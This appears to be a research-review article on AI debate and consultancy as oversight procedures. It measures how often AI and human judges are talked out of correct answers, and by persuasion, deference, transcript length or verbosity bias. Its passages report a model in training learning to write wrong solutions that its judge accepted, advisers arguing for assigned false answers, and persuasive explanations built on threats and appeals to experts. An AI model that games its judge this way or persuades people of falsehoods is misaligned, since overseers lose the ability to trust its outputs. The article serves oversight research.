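# Why assisted judges get questions wrong that they would answer correctly alone: persuasion, distraction, transcript length and bias

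## How judges are assisted, and what counts as a question they already know

Debate and consultancy are procedures for checking AI systems' answers. In both, a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, reads arguments from one or more AI advisers and then chooses the answer it thinks is correct. The advisers usually know more than the judge or reason better, and the procedures are meant to help the judge correctly answer questions it could not answer alone. But sometimes a judge that answers a question correctly alone answers it wrongly after reading the arguments. There are several possible explanations, and they call for different fixes.

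### Why a weaker judge has advisers

Much of the training of current AI models relies on judgments. A model performs a task, a judge rates the result, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common, so errors in the ratings end up in the model. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model writing code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that such cases are becoming more common because AI systems increasingly outperform people in competition mathematics and programming. Researchers call the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when a judge cannot easily recognise it "scalable oversight".

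The judge can be a model instead of a human. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect developers to use an existing model to supervise the training of a more capable successor. To imitate this, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When no critic disputed its solutions, the model in training learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted. Adding a critic that argued against the solutions kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer.

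An adviser can point to a flaw that the judge would not have found but can recognise on seeing it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one. Whether they were right depends partly on what the judge can check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that a person can easily compare two entries in a schedule, but that verifying a long proof in a single pass may exceed the reviewer's attention, knowledge or time.

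### One question under three procedures

One example is the question "Which planet has the hotter surface, Mercury or Venus?" The answer is Venus, because its thick carbon dioxide atmosphere keeps the surface near 465 °C day and night. Mercury is closer to the Sun but has almost no atmosphere, and its surface reaches about 430 °C at its hottest.

In direct question answering, the judge sees the question and the two options and picks one without advice. This is the baseline, and without it an experimenter cannot tell whether a debate contributed to a correct verdict.

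Consultancy gives the judge one adviser, called the consultant. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a comparison for debate. The experimenters tell the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. A consultant assigned Mercury makes the best case it can for that answer, the judge may ask it questions, and after some rounds the judge decides. Because a coin toss determines which answer the consultant defends, only its reasons can help the judge work out whether that answer is right.

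In debate, two advisers defend opposing answers, one Mercury and the other Venus, and each can attack what the other wrote. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses three rounds by default. In each round, the debaters either write at the same time, seeing only earlier rounds, or take turns, so the second can answer the first's latest argument. The judge then reads the whole transcript.

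Some experiments let the advisers choose a side. In open consultancy, as Kenton and colleagues (2024) call it, the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. On questions without a source article, that answer was correct 84% of the time, so it is evidence, and a judge who knows nothing about the subject does well to follow it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied another variant on programming and logic puzzles, in which one adviser proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge accepts or rejects the solution.

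### Hidden texts and shared information

The Mercury question gives every party the same material, unlike many debate experiments. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. The debaters had the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short excerpts they chose to reveal, at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) uses the same arrangement with AI models as the experts. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) points out that the judge must therefore decide on the quality of the arguments alone.

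A judge in that position has little accuracy to lose. Before reading any arguments, the human judges of Michael and colleagues put the probability of each answer between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. They were almost guessing, so nearly anything true that a debater revealed could help them. Consistent with this, Kenton and colleagues found in their 2024 experiments that debate was better than unaided answering on hidden-article tasks for every judge except the weakest, though no judge did better with a debate than with the article itself.

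The same experiments gave mixed results on tasks where the judge and debaters saw the same information. On those tasks, the judge that was the same model as the debaters scored lower after a debate than alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) suggests this is because debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Its questions concerned scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. When the experimenters had not planted any belief in them, the commercial models that served as judges answered between about 84% and 93% of the questions correctly before reading anything. The human judges in the debate condition started at 41%, and debate helped them.

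So a judge that shares the information can know the answer beforehand but doesn't always. A judge may also know the answer when the text is hidden from it, either because the question is general knowledge or, if the judge is a model, because it saw the text in training. Researchers therefore have to measure what the judge already knows question by question.

### Known questions and harmful flips

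A known question is one that the judge reliably answers correctly alone. Experimenters establish this by asking the question several times, because one correct answer is weak evidence. Suppose a judge either knows the answer to a two-option question or guesses evenly between the options. If it scores 75%, it knows half the answers and guesses the other half, getting half of those right, so a third of its correct answers are lucky guesses. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) makes a similar estimate for four-option tests, in experiments where models learned that several peer models disagreed with them. It estimates that guesses made up roughly 12% of correct answers on a broad-knowledge test and as much as 57% on a very hard science test.

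Asking the same question several times removes most of the luck. A judge that guesses afresh each time has only a 1 in 32 chance of getting five out of five right. But the answers must be able to vary. A model set to produce its single most probable answer will repeat the same guess every time it gets the same prompt, and a model that tends to pick the first option will seem to know the answer whenever the right one is listed first. Sampling with some randomness and shuffling the options guard against both problems.

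A harmful flip is a change from a correct answer given alone to a wrong answer given after reading the transcript. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, measure the same kind of change under the name "harmful revision". If *t* is the true answer, *a*₀ the model's first answer and *a*₁ its second, their rate is

P(*a*₁ ≠ *t* | *a*₀ = *t*),

the share of initially correct answers that end up wrong. Some of these changes owe nothing to what the model read in between. In Hu and Qu's experiments a plain request to double-check overturned about a tenth of correct answers. The share of answers that change on a repeated request with no new information is the re-asking rate, and only harmful flips in excess of it count against the transcript.

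Average accuracy can conceal all this, because a transcript also corrects errors. Let *A* be the judge's accuracy alone, *h* the rate at which it abandons correct answers and *b* the rate at which it repairs wrong ones. Its accuracy changes by

(1 − *A*)*b* − *Ah*.

At *A* = 0.5, the judge gains whenever it corrects errors at a higher rate than it abandons right answers. At *A* = 0.9, it has nine right answers for every wrong one, so it gains only if *b* is more than nine times *h*. A judge that already knows most of the answers therefore needs to be very selective about which arguments it lets change its answer. On questions it already knows, the judge has no errors to correct, so listening can only lower its accuracy or leave it unchanged.

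### One failure, four readings

In this invented example, a model judge has answered "Venus" ten times out of ten when asked which planet is hottest. It then reads a debate between two advisers. The first writes, "The answer is Mercury. It is much closer to the Sun than Venus and receives more than three times as much sunlight per square metre. More energy means a hotter surface." The second writes, "Venus is hotter. Its atmosphere traps heat." The first adviser then writes four paragraphs about Mercury's iron core, its craters and the spacecraft that mapped it, ending with "Planetary scientists agree that the answer is Mercury." The second repeats the point about the atmosphere. The judge answers, "Mercury, because it is closest to the Sun and receives the most energy."

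The argument may have convinced the judge. The figure for sunlight is correct, and the false step, from energy received to surface temperature, is easy to miss. If it did, the judge gave the wrong reasons more weight than both its own knowledge and the thin reply. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, report similar failures in models that judge answers about images. Plausible explanations led the models to accept wrong answers even to easy questions that they mostly answered correctly themselves.

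The judge may have deferred to the first adviser, who said "the answer is Mercury" twice and invoked the experts, and adopted the answer without checking the reasons. Elasky and colleagues distinguish a judge that treats an adviser's speech as a claim to verify from one that treats it as testimony to summarise. Deference can be sensible. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people consulted a language model, and they suggest that some of the benefit on factual questions may have come from people answering when they knew and deferring to the model when they did not. That policy never produces a harmful flip as long as the judge can tell which questions it knows, so a deferring judge that abandons "Venus" has either failed to recognise that it knew the answer or trusted the adviser over its own knowledge.

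Perhaps the judge lost track of the question as it read, because the one sentence that mattered, about the atmosphere, was surrounded by paragraphs on craters and spacecraft. Or perhaps the order and length of the arguments biased it, since the Mercury adviser spoke first and wrote several times as much.

The judge's explanation cites sunlight, which fits the first reading, but a judge that had deferred could have used the same phrase afterwards to justify its verdict. Hu and Qu found that models that changed their answers under pressure rarely mentioned the pressure in their explanations. Distinguishing between the readings requires experiments that vary one feature of the transcript at a time.

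The remedy depends on why the judge erred. If the judge was convinced, the Venus adviser should have given the two surface temperatures and named the false step. A judge that defers would not have weighed that reply. It needs a reason to check claims, or a transcript in which the speakers state their answers less insistently. For a judge that loses track, a shorter transcript may be enough, or an instruction to restate the relevant evidence before deciding. Cutting the paragraphs on craters would not help a judge already persuaded by the opening argument, which is only three sentences long. Swapping the order of the speakers corrects for a preference for the first speaker but does not make the argument less persuasive. When Kenton and colleagues ran debates in both orders in 2024, their judges' average accuracy did not change significantly, although many of the judges did prefer one position.

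Hussain and Nielbo tested six ways of making models keep correct answers when other models disagree. The methods that succeeded also made the models less willing to accept a correct answer after an initial mistake, though asking the model to reason before it answers was a partial exception.

### The length effect and verbosity bias

Two of these explanations involve long transcripts and are easy to confuse. The length effect is a fall in accuracy caused by the total amount of text, whichever side wrote it. Verbosity bias is a preference for the side that wrote more, regardless of quality.

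A length effect and verbosity bias predict different results depending on where filler, text with no bearing on the question, is added to the Mercury debate. If each side gets 500 words of filler, a length effect lowers accuracy, while verbosity bias has no added effect because the difference in length stays the same. If all the filler goes to the Venus adviser, verbosity bias should make the judge more accurate, while a length effect still makes it less accurate. If it all goes to the Mercury adviser, both predict more errors, which is why the invented debate above cannot distinguish them. The errors should also differ in kind. A judge that cannot follow the debate at all has to guess and still gets about half of all two-option questions right, whereas one that always sides with the longer speaker gets every question wrong when that speaker is always wrong.

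*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five language models did markedly worse on mathematics, question answering and coding as their input grew, even when they could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. The tasks involved no rival speakers, so a preference for the longer argument cannot explain the drop.

In early debate training runs without word limits, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic's output grew substantially and the critic came to win on almost every problem. They attributed this to verbosity bias in the judge. Such a one-sided result does look more like a preference for length than like confusion, but a longer critique also has room for more objections, so some of the critic's wins may have come from what it said. Limiting critiques to 150 words restored the balance, but sometimes left the critic too little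 room to explain a real error clearly.

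## How often assistance turns right answers into wrong ones

### Counting answers before and after

Harmful flips become visible when an experimenter sets a judge's answers before and after the transcript side by side. Carro and colleagues collected both from several models, asking each time which of two statements was true. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging debates, their percentages correspond to these counts:

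| | Right after the debate | Wrong after the debate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 169 | 11 | 180 |
| **Wrong before** | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| **Total** | 179 | 17 | 196 |

With assistance, the judge's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 91.3%, a net loss of one correct answer across 196 questions. The judge changed 21 answers, 11 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. It corrected 62.5% of its wrong answers and abandoned only 6.1% of its right ones, but accuracy still fell because it had started with about eleven right answers for every wrong one.

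Assistance can turn as many right answers wrong as it turns wrong answers right. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Where the copies disagreed, each answered again, in one condition after reconsidering alone and in another after reading the others' answers and reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the others' reasoning turned 107 wrong majority answers right and 107 right ones wrong, so the majority vote was right on 77.35% of questions in both conditions.

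A small average loss in accuracy can also come from a few contested questions. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of small models that debate their verdicts. In one panel, accuracy fell from 87.81% for the model judging alone to 87.04% after debate. Panels that agreed at the outset did not debate, so they kept their right answers. When the panel was split, the judge that had started with the right answer gave it up in 35–40% of cases.

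Flip rates also depend on the denominator. Carro and colleagues divide by all the questions, whereas the harmful flip rate divides by the questions the judge first got right. Switching from the first method to the second raises Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate only from 5.6% to 6.1%, but it nearly doubles the rate for the people who judged consultancies in the same study. Of 80 participants, 18 went from right to wrong, which is 22.5% of all participants but 44% of the 41 who had been right.

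Studies can also take the "before" answer from partway through a debate instead of from direct question answering. Elasky and colleagues examined programming problems on which the judge was right after the opening statements and wrong after the full debate. This comparison shows the effect of the later rounds, but it misses cases where the opening statements had already turned a right answer into a wrong one.

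### Lucky guesses

Suppose a judge answers 100 two-option questions. It knows the answers to 60 and guesses on the other 40, getting about 20 of those right, so it scores about 80. The experimenter then asks all 100 questions again, still without assistance. The judge guesses afresh on the 40 it doesn't know, and about 10 of the 20 it had guessed right are now wrong. If the judge had read a transcript between the two rounds, the experimenter would have counted about 10 harmful flips among 80 right answers, a rate of 12.5%, even if the transcript had no effect.

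Requiring five right answers out of five removes most of this. All 60 known questions pass, along with 40/32 = 1.25 of the guessed ones. When the experimenter asks a sixth time, the judge gets about 0.6 of these 61.25 questions wrong, an apparent harm of 1%. In general, if the judge knows *k* questions, guesses on *g* and has to be right *n* times out of *n* to qualify, the apparent harm is

(*g*/2ⁿ⁺¹) / (*k* + *g*/2ⁿ).

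With two qualifying answers it is still 7%, and with three it is about 4%.

Real judges answer some questions correctly most of the time without fully knowing the answer. A judge that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing the five-answer test, and then a 10% chance of getting the question wrong the next time. So the experimenter still needs to measure the re-asking rate on the selected questions after the screening.

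A majority vote is a weaker safeguard. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that can run code and query databases to check whether another AI system has completed a task. They ran each judgment three times and took the majority verdict, then ran it three more times with a false note claiming that an expert had reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. Brown and colleagues say this design lets them attribute any change to the note rather than to variation between runs.

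Taking the majority of three verdicts removes only some of the noise. If a judge is right 80% of the time on a case, the majority is right about 90% of the time, which halves the error rate. But if the judge is guessing at random, the majority is right only half the time, and a second majority will contradict the first half the time, with or without a note. Guessing alone could produce a 40% flip rate only if four in five of the correct verdicts were guesses, so the note almost certainly caused most of the flips.

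### Measuring the re-asking rate

Hao and colleagues' experiment includes a control that most studies lack, in which copies of GPT-4o reconsidered their answers with no information about the other copies. The copies had disagreed on 1,048 of the 4,900 questions, and the analysis used 1,040 of these, which gave 5,200 answers. When the copies reconsidered, they changed 37% of these answers. They changed 452 right answers to wrong ones, 727 wrong answers to right ones, and 744 wrong answers to other wrong ones. About 1,918 of the original answers were right, so reconsideration alone overturned nearly a quarter of the right answers.

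The figure is this high partly because it covers only questions on which copies of one model disagreed. The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when asked to "reconsider" but only 8.8% when asked to answer again. Both prompts included the model's earlier answer, which probably made the model less likely to switch. When it answered the same questions three times from scratch, 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed.

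A re-asking rate therefore has to come from a control that matches the experiment. If the judge reads the debate in a new session without its first answer, the control should be a fresh answer. If the judge sees its first answer and a request to think again, the control should include both. A mismatch can produce absurd results. On its own set of disputed questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers when it reconsidered alone and 48% when it saw what the other copies had answered. Subtracting the first rate from the second would imply that disagreement makes a model less likely to change its answers. Hao and colleagues' explanation is that the request to reconsider makes this model very unstable and that the other answers narrow its choices.

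The effect is still substantial after excluding answers that changed when the model was simply asked to reconsider. GPT-4o kept 1,466 right answers when asked to reconsider, but it switched 295 of them (20%) to a wrong answer when it saw only what the other copies had chosen. Some of the 295 may still have been unstable guesses, since a model can repeat a guess when asked once to reconsider. Constructed wrong arguments increased the adoption of wrong answers further.

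Instability alone doesn't lower average accuracy. In the 100-question example, the judge gets 10 lucky guesses wrong the second time, but it also gets 10 unlucky guesses right, so it scores 80 again. When a judge answers twice independently under the same conditions, changes from right to wrong are as common on average as changes from wrong to right. A clear surplus of changes from right to wrong therefore suggests a cause other than instability. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare before-and-after answers, checks for this surplus. This reasoning doesn't apply to questions screened for right answers, because the judge has no wrong answers to correct on those.

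### Discriminability and criterion

A transcript can cost a judge right answers in two ways. It can make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, or it can make the judge readier to accept whatever an adviser proposes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, has a separate measure for each. Let *H* be the share of right advice that the judge accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice that it accepts. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0, *z*(0.84) ≈ 1 and *z*(0.16) ≈ −1. Then discriminability is

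*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

and the criterion is

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A judge that accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a *d*′ of zero. The value of *c* is negative if a judge tends to accept advice and positive if it tends to reject it.

A judge that accepts 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice has a *d*′ of 1 and a *c* of −0.5. If it becomes more sceptical and accepts 50% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice, its *c* rises to +0.5, but its *d*′ is still 1 because it is no better at telling right advice from wrong. If half the advice is right, its accuracy is 67% in both cases.

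The criterion for accepting advice matters much more once the judge knows most of the answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who, when they disagree with an AI adviser, either accepts its answer or keeps their own. If the person is right with probability *p*ₕ and the adviser with probability *p*ₐ, the person loses right answers on a share *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₐ)*F* of questions and gains them on a share (1 − *p*ₕ)*p*ₐ*H*, where *F* and *H* are the rates at which they accept wrong and right advice. Suppose the person is right 90% of the time and the adviser half the time. With the accepting criterion from the example, the person loses 22.5 percentage points of accuracy and gains 4.2. With the sceptical one, they lose 7.2 and gain 2.5. Advice lowers accuracy in both cases, but the sceptical criterion reduces the net loss from about 18 points to about 5, even though the person is no better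 at telling right advice from wrong.

Assistance can also make judges too sceptical. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews and accept or reject them. For the same recommendation and reviews, they varied how thoroughly the recommending assistant described its own checking. The models rejected almost every bad recommendation, however thorough the description was. But as the descriptions became more elaborate, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of good recommendations to 96%. Three open-weight models showed most of the effect, while two of Anthropic's Claude models barely changed.

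Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in criterion. They treat rejection as the positive response, so a negative *c* in their paper means a readiness to reject. The models already rejected nearly all the bad recommendations, so that rate could hardly rise, and the data are more informative about false rejections than about discriminability. Instructions can also make a judge readier to reject. Elasky and colleagues found that telling a judge to work out its own check and to treat the proposer's defence as biased led the smaller of two judges to overrule correct solutions when it was shown only one side, but hardly changed the larger judge.

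### Losses among model judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found an early sign that assistance could do harm, on tasks where the judge and the debaters had the same information. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. The strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, and the weakest, the small open-weight Gemma 7B, were both more accurate alone than after a debate. Of the judges between them in strength, GPT-3.5 gained from debate and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Changing the number of rounds had no significant effect on accuracy.

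Kenton and colleagues suspected that training was partly the cause, because models are mostly trained and benchmarked on direct questions, which makes judging a debate an unfamiliar task. Their figures are averages, so they do not show how many of the judges' answers changed from right to wrong.

Carro and colleagues report how often judges switched from right to wrong and from wrong to right with more recent models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and the judges saw the debates in both speaking orders. In consultancy, Claude argued for the true statement in one run and the false one in another. The judge chose a statement before reading and again afterwards. The counts below are again calculated from the published percentages and cover judges without a planted belief.

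| Judge and procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 22 of 162 | 7 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.8% | 11 of 171 | 8 of 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11 of 180 | 10 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0 of 184 | 6 of 14 |
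| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 |

Under consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4 changed three times as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right, which is hard to explain by random re-answering. Its drop in accuracy was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.041), while a similar drop under debate narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.068). The 22 answers it lost under consultancy were 14% of those it got right alone, but the consultant argued for the wrong statement in only about half the sessions. If nearly all the losses happened in those sessions, as seems likely, a consultant arguing for the wrong statement talked the judge out of roughly a quarter of its right answers.

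GPT-5.2 read the same kind of debates and improved significantly. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to learn from them. This is in line with the 2024 result for Gemini Pro 1.5, but they did not vary the ability gap directly. It also does not easily explain the results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which both started out about as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4 or more so and did not become less accurate.

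Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, had the largest fall in accuracy, from 72.3% before the debates to 47.5% after them, which is slightly worse than chance. Most of the drop came from debates in which the side defending the true statement spoke second. The model was right in 27.3% of those debates, compared with 67.7% when that side spoke first. Two other small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, fell by about 10 percentage points each, but those drops were not statistically significant.

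Carro and colleagues had no control in which judges were simply asked again, and they took only one answer from each judge beforehand. They ran the commercial models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word. This reduces random variation but doesn't eliminate it. Hao and colleagues used the same setting, and their copies of GPT-4o still disagreed on more than a fifth of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 11 right answers and gained 10, which could therefore be mostly noise, but Gemma's fall of 25 points is too large to be mostly noise.

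### Losses among people

People are harder to screen for guessing than models, because a person asked the same question five times will remember the earlier answers. Their stated confidence is a rough substitute for repeated questioning. In Carro and colleagues' study, people's average confidence before reading was only 55–60 on a scale from 0 to 100, so many of their right answers were probably guesses. Those who judged consultancies abandoned 44% of their right answers and corrected 41% of their wrong ones. The pattern would be much the same if people knew nothing about the subject and went along with a consultant that was right half the time. Debate did better, with only 4 of 38 people who had been right switching to the wrong statement and 19 of 54 who had been wrong switching to the right one.

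In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics whether specific claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o acted as consultant or as both debaters, and could cite scientific sources. Among the mainstream participants, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% in debates and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% in consultancies. They went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, or about 13% and 36% of the cases where their first answer was right.

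The consultancy results provide a makeshift control for the effect of asking people the same question again. In 135 sessions across both groups, the participant started with the right answer and the consultant argued for it, yet 14 of these sessions (10%) ended with a wrong answer. In another 140 sessions, the participant started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, and 51% ended with a wrong answer. An agreeing consultant should, if anything, make people more likely to keep their answers, so the error rate from re-asking alone may be above 10%. It would have to be several times higher to explain the gap. The gap was wider among mainstream participants, at 9% against 61%.

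Confidence only partly protected participants from being talked out of a right answer. Among those who were right at first and rated their confidence at 70 or more out of 100, consultancy led 27% to the wrong answer and debate led 13%. Consultancy overturned 41% of the right answers given with low confidence.

After a consultancy, the mainstream participants accepted the consultant's answer in 93 of the 108 sessions in which it was right and in 85 of the 119 in which it was wrong (*d*′ = 0.52, *c* = −0.83). Their initial answers had matched the one the consultant would later defend in 68 and 43 of those sessions, respectively (*d*′ = 0.69, *c* ≈ 0). The drop in discriminability is small and could easily be chance with so few sessions. The shift in criterion is much larger, from neutral to a strong inclination to accept the consultant's answer.

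Under consultancy, the sceptics' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3% and their *d*′ rose from 0.47 to 0.83. Their criterion moved too, but only to −0.49. They accepted about half of the wrong advice, compared with 71% for the mainstream participants. Each participant judged several claims, so a few especially trusting or wary people could have influenced these figures.

### Beliefs planted by a prompt

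In many of their runs, Carro and colleagues used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to give some model judges a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. With a true belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% after consultancy. A belief assigned by a prompt is not the same as knowledge, so this drop does not necessarily show a judge being talked out of what it knows. The prompt instructed the judge to answer from the assigned perspective and also to revise its view if it met strong enough reasons, so a changed answer may show only how the model balanced the two instructions.

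As a judge with no planted belief, GPT-5.2 answered 85% of the questions correctly. With a false belief in its prompt, it answered 17% correctly before the debate and 6% after it. The model still knew the facts but was playing someone who believed otherwise, and reading the debate made it play the part more consistently. Counting those changed answers as harmful flips would confuse better role-play with lost knowledge. The confidence of judges with false beliefs also followed the planted belief more closely than it followed the truth.

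Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas built from their participants' ages, politics and views on COVID-19, and had it judge the same debates. Its verdicts matched those of the people it was imitating 66% of the time, compared with 68% when it had no persona.

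## Arguments that outweigh what the judge knew

The simplest explanation for a harmful flip is that the judge found the argument for the wrong answer convincing. Changing an answer in response to an argument is often sensible, since advisers would be no use to a judge that never did. It goes wrong when the judge gives an argument too much weight.

### Persuasion as a change in the odds

Bayes' rule puts a number on that weight. A judge that is 90% sure the answer is Venus holds odds of 9 to 1 on Venus. The weight of an argument for Mercury depends on how much likelier the judge would be to meet that argument if Mercury were the answer than if Venus were. This number is the likelihood ratio, and the judge divides its odds on Venus by it:

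new odds = old odds ÷ likelihood ratio.

Suppose the judge treats the argument about sunlight as 12 times more likely if Mercury is the answer than if Venus is. Its odds on Venus fall to 9 to 12, a probability of 9/21, or 43%, and it answers Mercury.

Any ratio above 9 would have changed this judge's answer. A judge that is 60% sure changes its answer at any ratio above 1.5, and one that is 99% sure does so only above 99. If judges always report the option they think is likelier, asking them the same question repeatedly won't reveal this difference in confidence, so some known answers may be much easier to overturn than others.

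### What an assigned argument is worth

When an adviser argues for an assigned answer, a ratio of 12 is usually far too high. The adviser's statement that the answer is Mercury has a ratio of 1, because the adviser would have made it whichever planet was hotter. The adviser's reasons count only to the extent that advisers find reasons this good more often for true answers than for false ones. If 60% of advisers defending true answers and 30% of those defending false ones could produce an equally convincing argument, the ratio is 2. The judge's odds then fall to 9 to 2, and it is still 82% sure of Venus.

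A judge should not give more weight to a fact it has already taken into account. If the judge knew that Mercury is closer to the Sun when it set its odds at 9 to 1, lowering those odds when it hears the fact again counts the fact twice.

A convincing argument is even weaker evidence when the adviser wrote many drafts and submitted the best one. Suppose a single draft is convincing 60% of the time when it argues for a true answer and 10% of the time when it argues for a false one, a ratio of 6. With 16 drafts, an adviser arguing for a true answer almost always has a convincing one, but an adviser arguing for a false answer has one 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), so the ratio drops to about 1.2. A judge that still assumes a ratio of 6 will make more mistakes as the advisers get better at selecting drafts.

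Debate offers some protection because the ratios multiply. If the judge also gives the reply for Venus a ratio of 12, the two arguments cancel and the odds return to 9 to 1. Even a much weaker reply would keep Venus the more likely answer, as long as its ratio was above 4/3. Debate can also correct for a judge that gives every argument six times the weight it deserves. Such a judge will often go wrong with one adviser, but with two equally good advisers on opposite sides, the factors of six cancel. The protection fails when the reply is as weak as "Its atmosphere traps heat", which may get a ratio barely above 1.

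### One answer with different explanations

In October 2026 Cai and colleagues tested how much an explanation affects a judge's assessment of an answer. Their benchmark, JUPE, keeps the proposed answer fixed and changes only the explanation. The judges were 14 models that can read images, from an open-weight model with 2 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They assessed answers to questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that are not there. The main set has 180 questions, with 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, and chose one of four labels from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

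A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote the answers and explanations of 80 to 100 words. Plain explanations justify an answer after the fact. Reasoning traces are what the model wrote while working the answer out. Persuasive explanations rewrite those traces with one of 41 techniques, including compliments, threats and appeals to experts. One question asks which country on a chart ends with the second-lowest GDP per person, and the proposed answer is Ethiopia. The plain explanation uses the end points of the lines to place Ethiopia just above Pakistan. A persuasive version makes the same observations but adds the claim that everyone would accept this way of reading the chart.

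There were also two controls. The empty explanation sounds analytical but has no content, with phrases such as "several key visual elements stand out" and no element named. The mismatched explanation is a real reasoning trace from a different question in the same field. The table gives averages over the 14 judges, with the change in criterion *c* measured from the condition without an explanation. A negative change means the judges became more willing to accept answers.

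| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 |

The three plausible kinds of explanation made judges accept more wrong answers and more right ones, by similar amounts. Discriminability, or *d*′, rose by between 0.04 and 0.09 on average. The confidence intervals all included zero and ranged from about −0.16 to +0.31, so the data do not exclude a modest change in either direction. Because the gains on right answers nearly offset the losses on wrong ones, overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%.

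As roughly estimated from the averages, a plain explanation multiplied the judges' odds of accepting an answer by about 1.7 when the answer was wrong and 2.1 when it was right. GPT-5.4 mini wrote an explanation for every answer, right or wrong, so the existence of a coherent explanation should have barely changed the odds. An explanation could help a judge only through its specific claims about the image, and only if the judge checked them.

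An average change of a factor of 2 would not overturn a confident verdict, but the changes on some answers were much larger. When judges had labelled a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted it 36–39% of the time once it came with a plausible explanation, and labelled it "definitely correct" 23% of the time. With an empty explanation, they accepted 10% of these answers and labelled 7% "definitely correct". The empty explanation controls for the effect of asking again, because it keeps the prompt format and label shuffling the same but gives the judge no new reason to change its verdict. Subtracting its 10% acceptance rate leaves 26 to 29 percentage points that depend on what the explanations contained.

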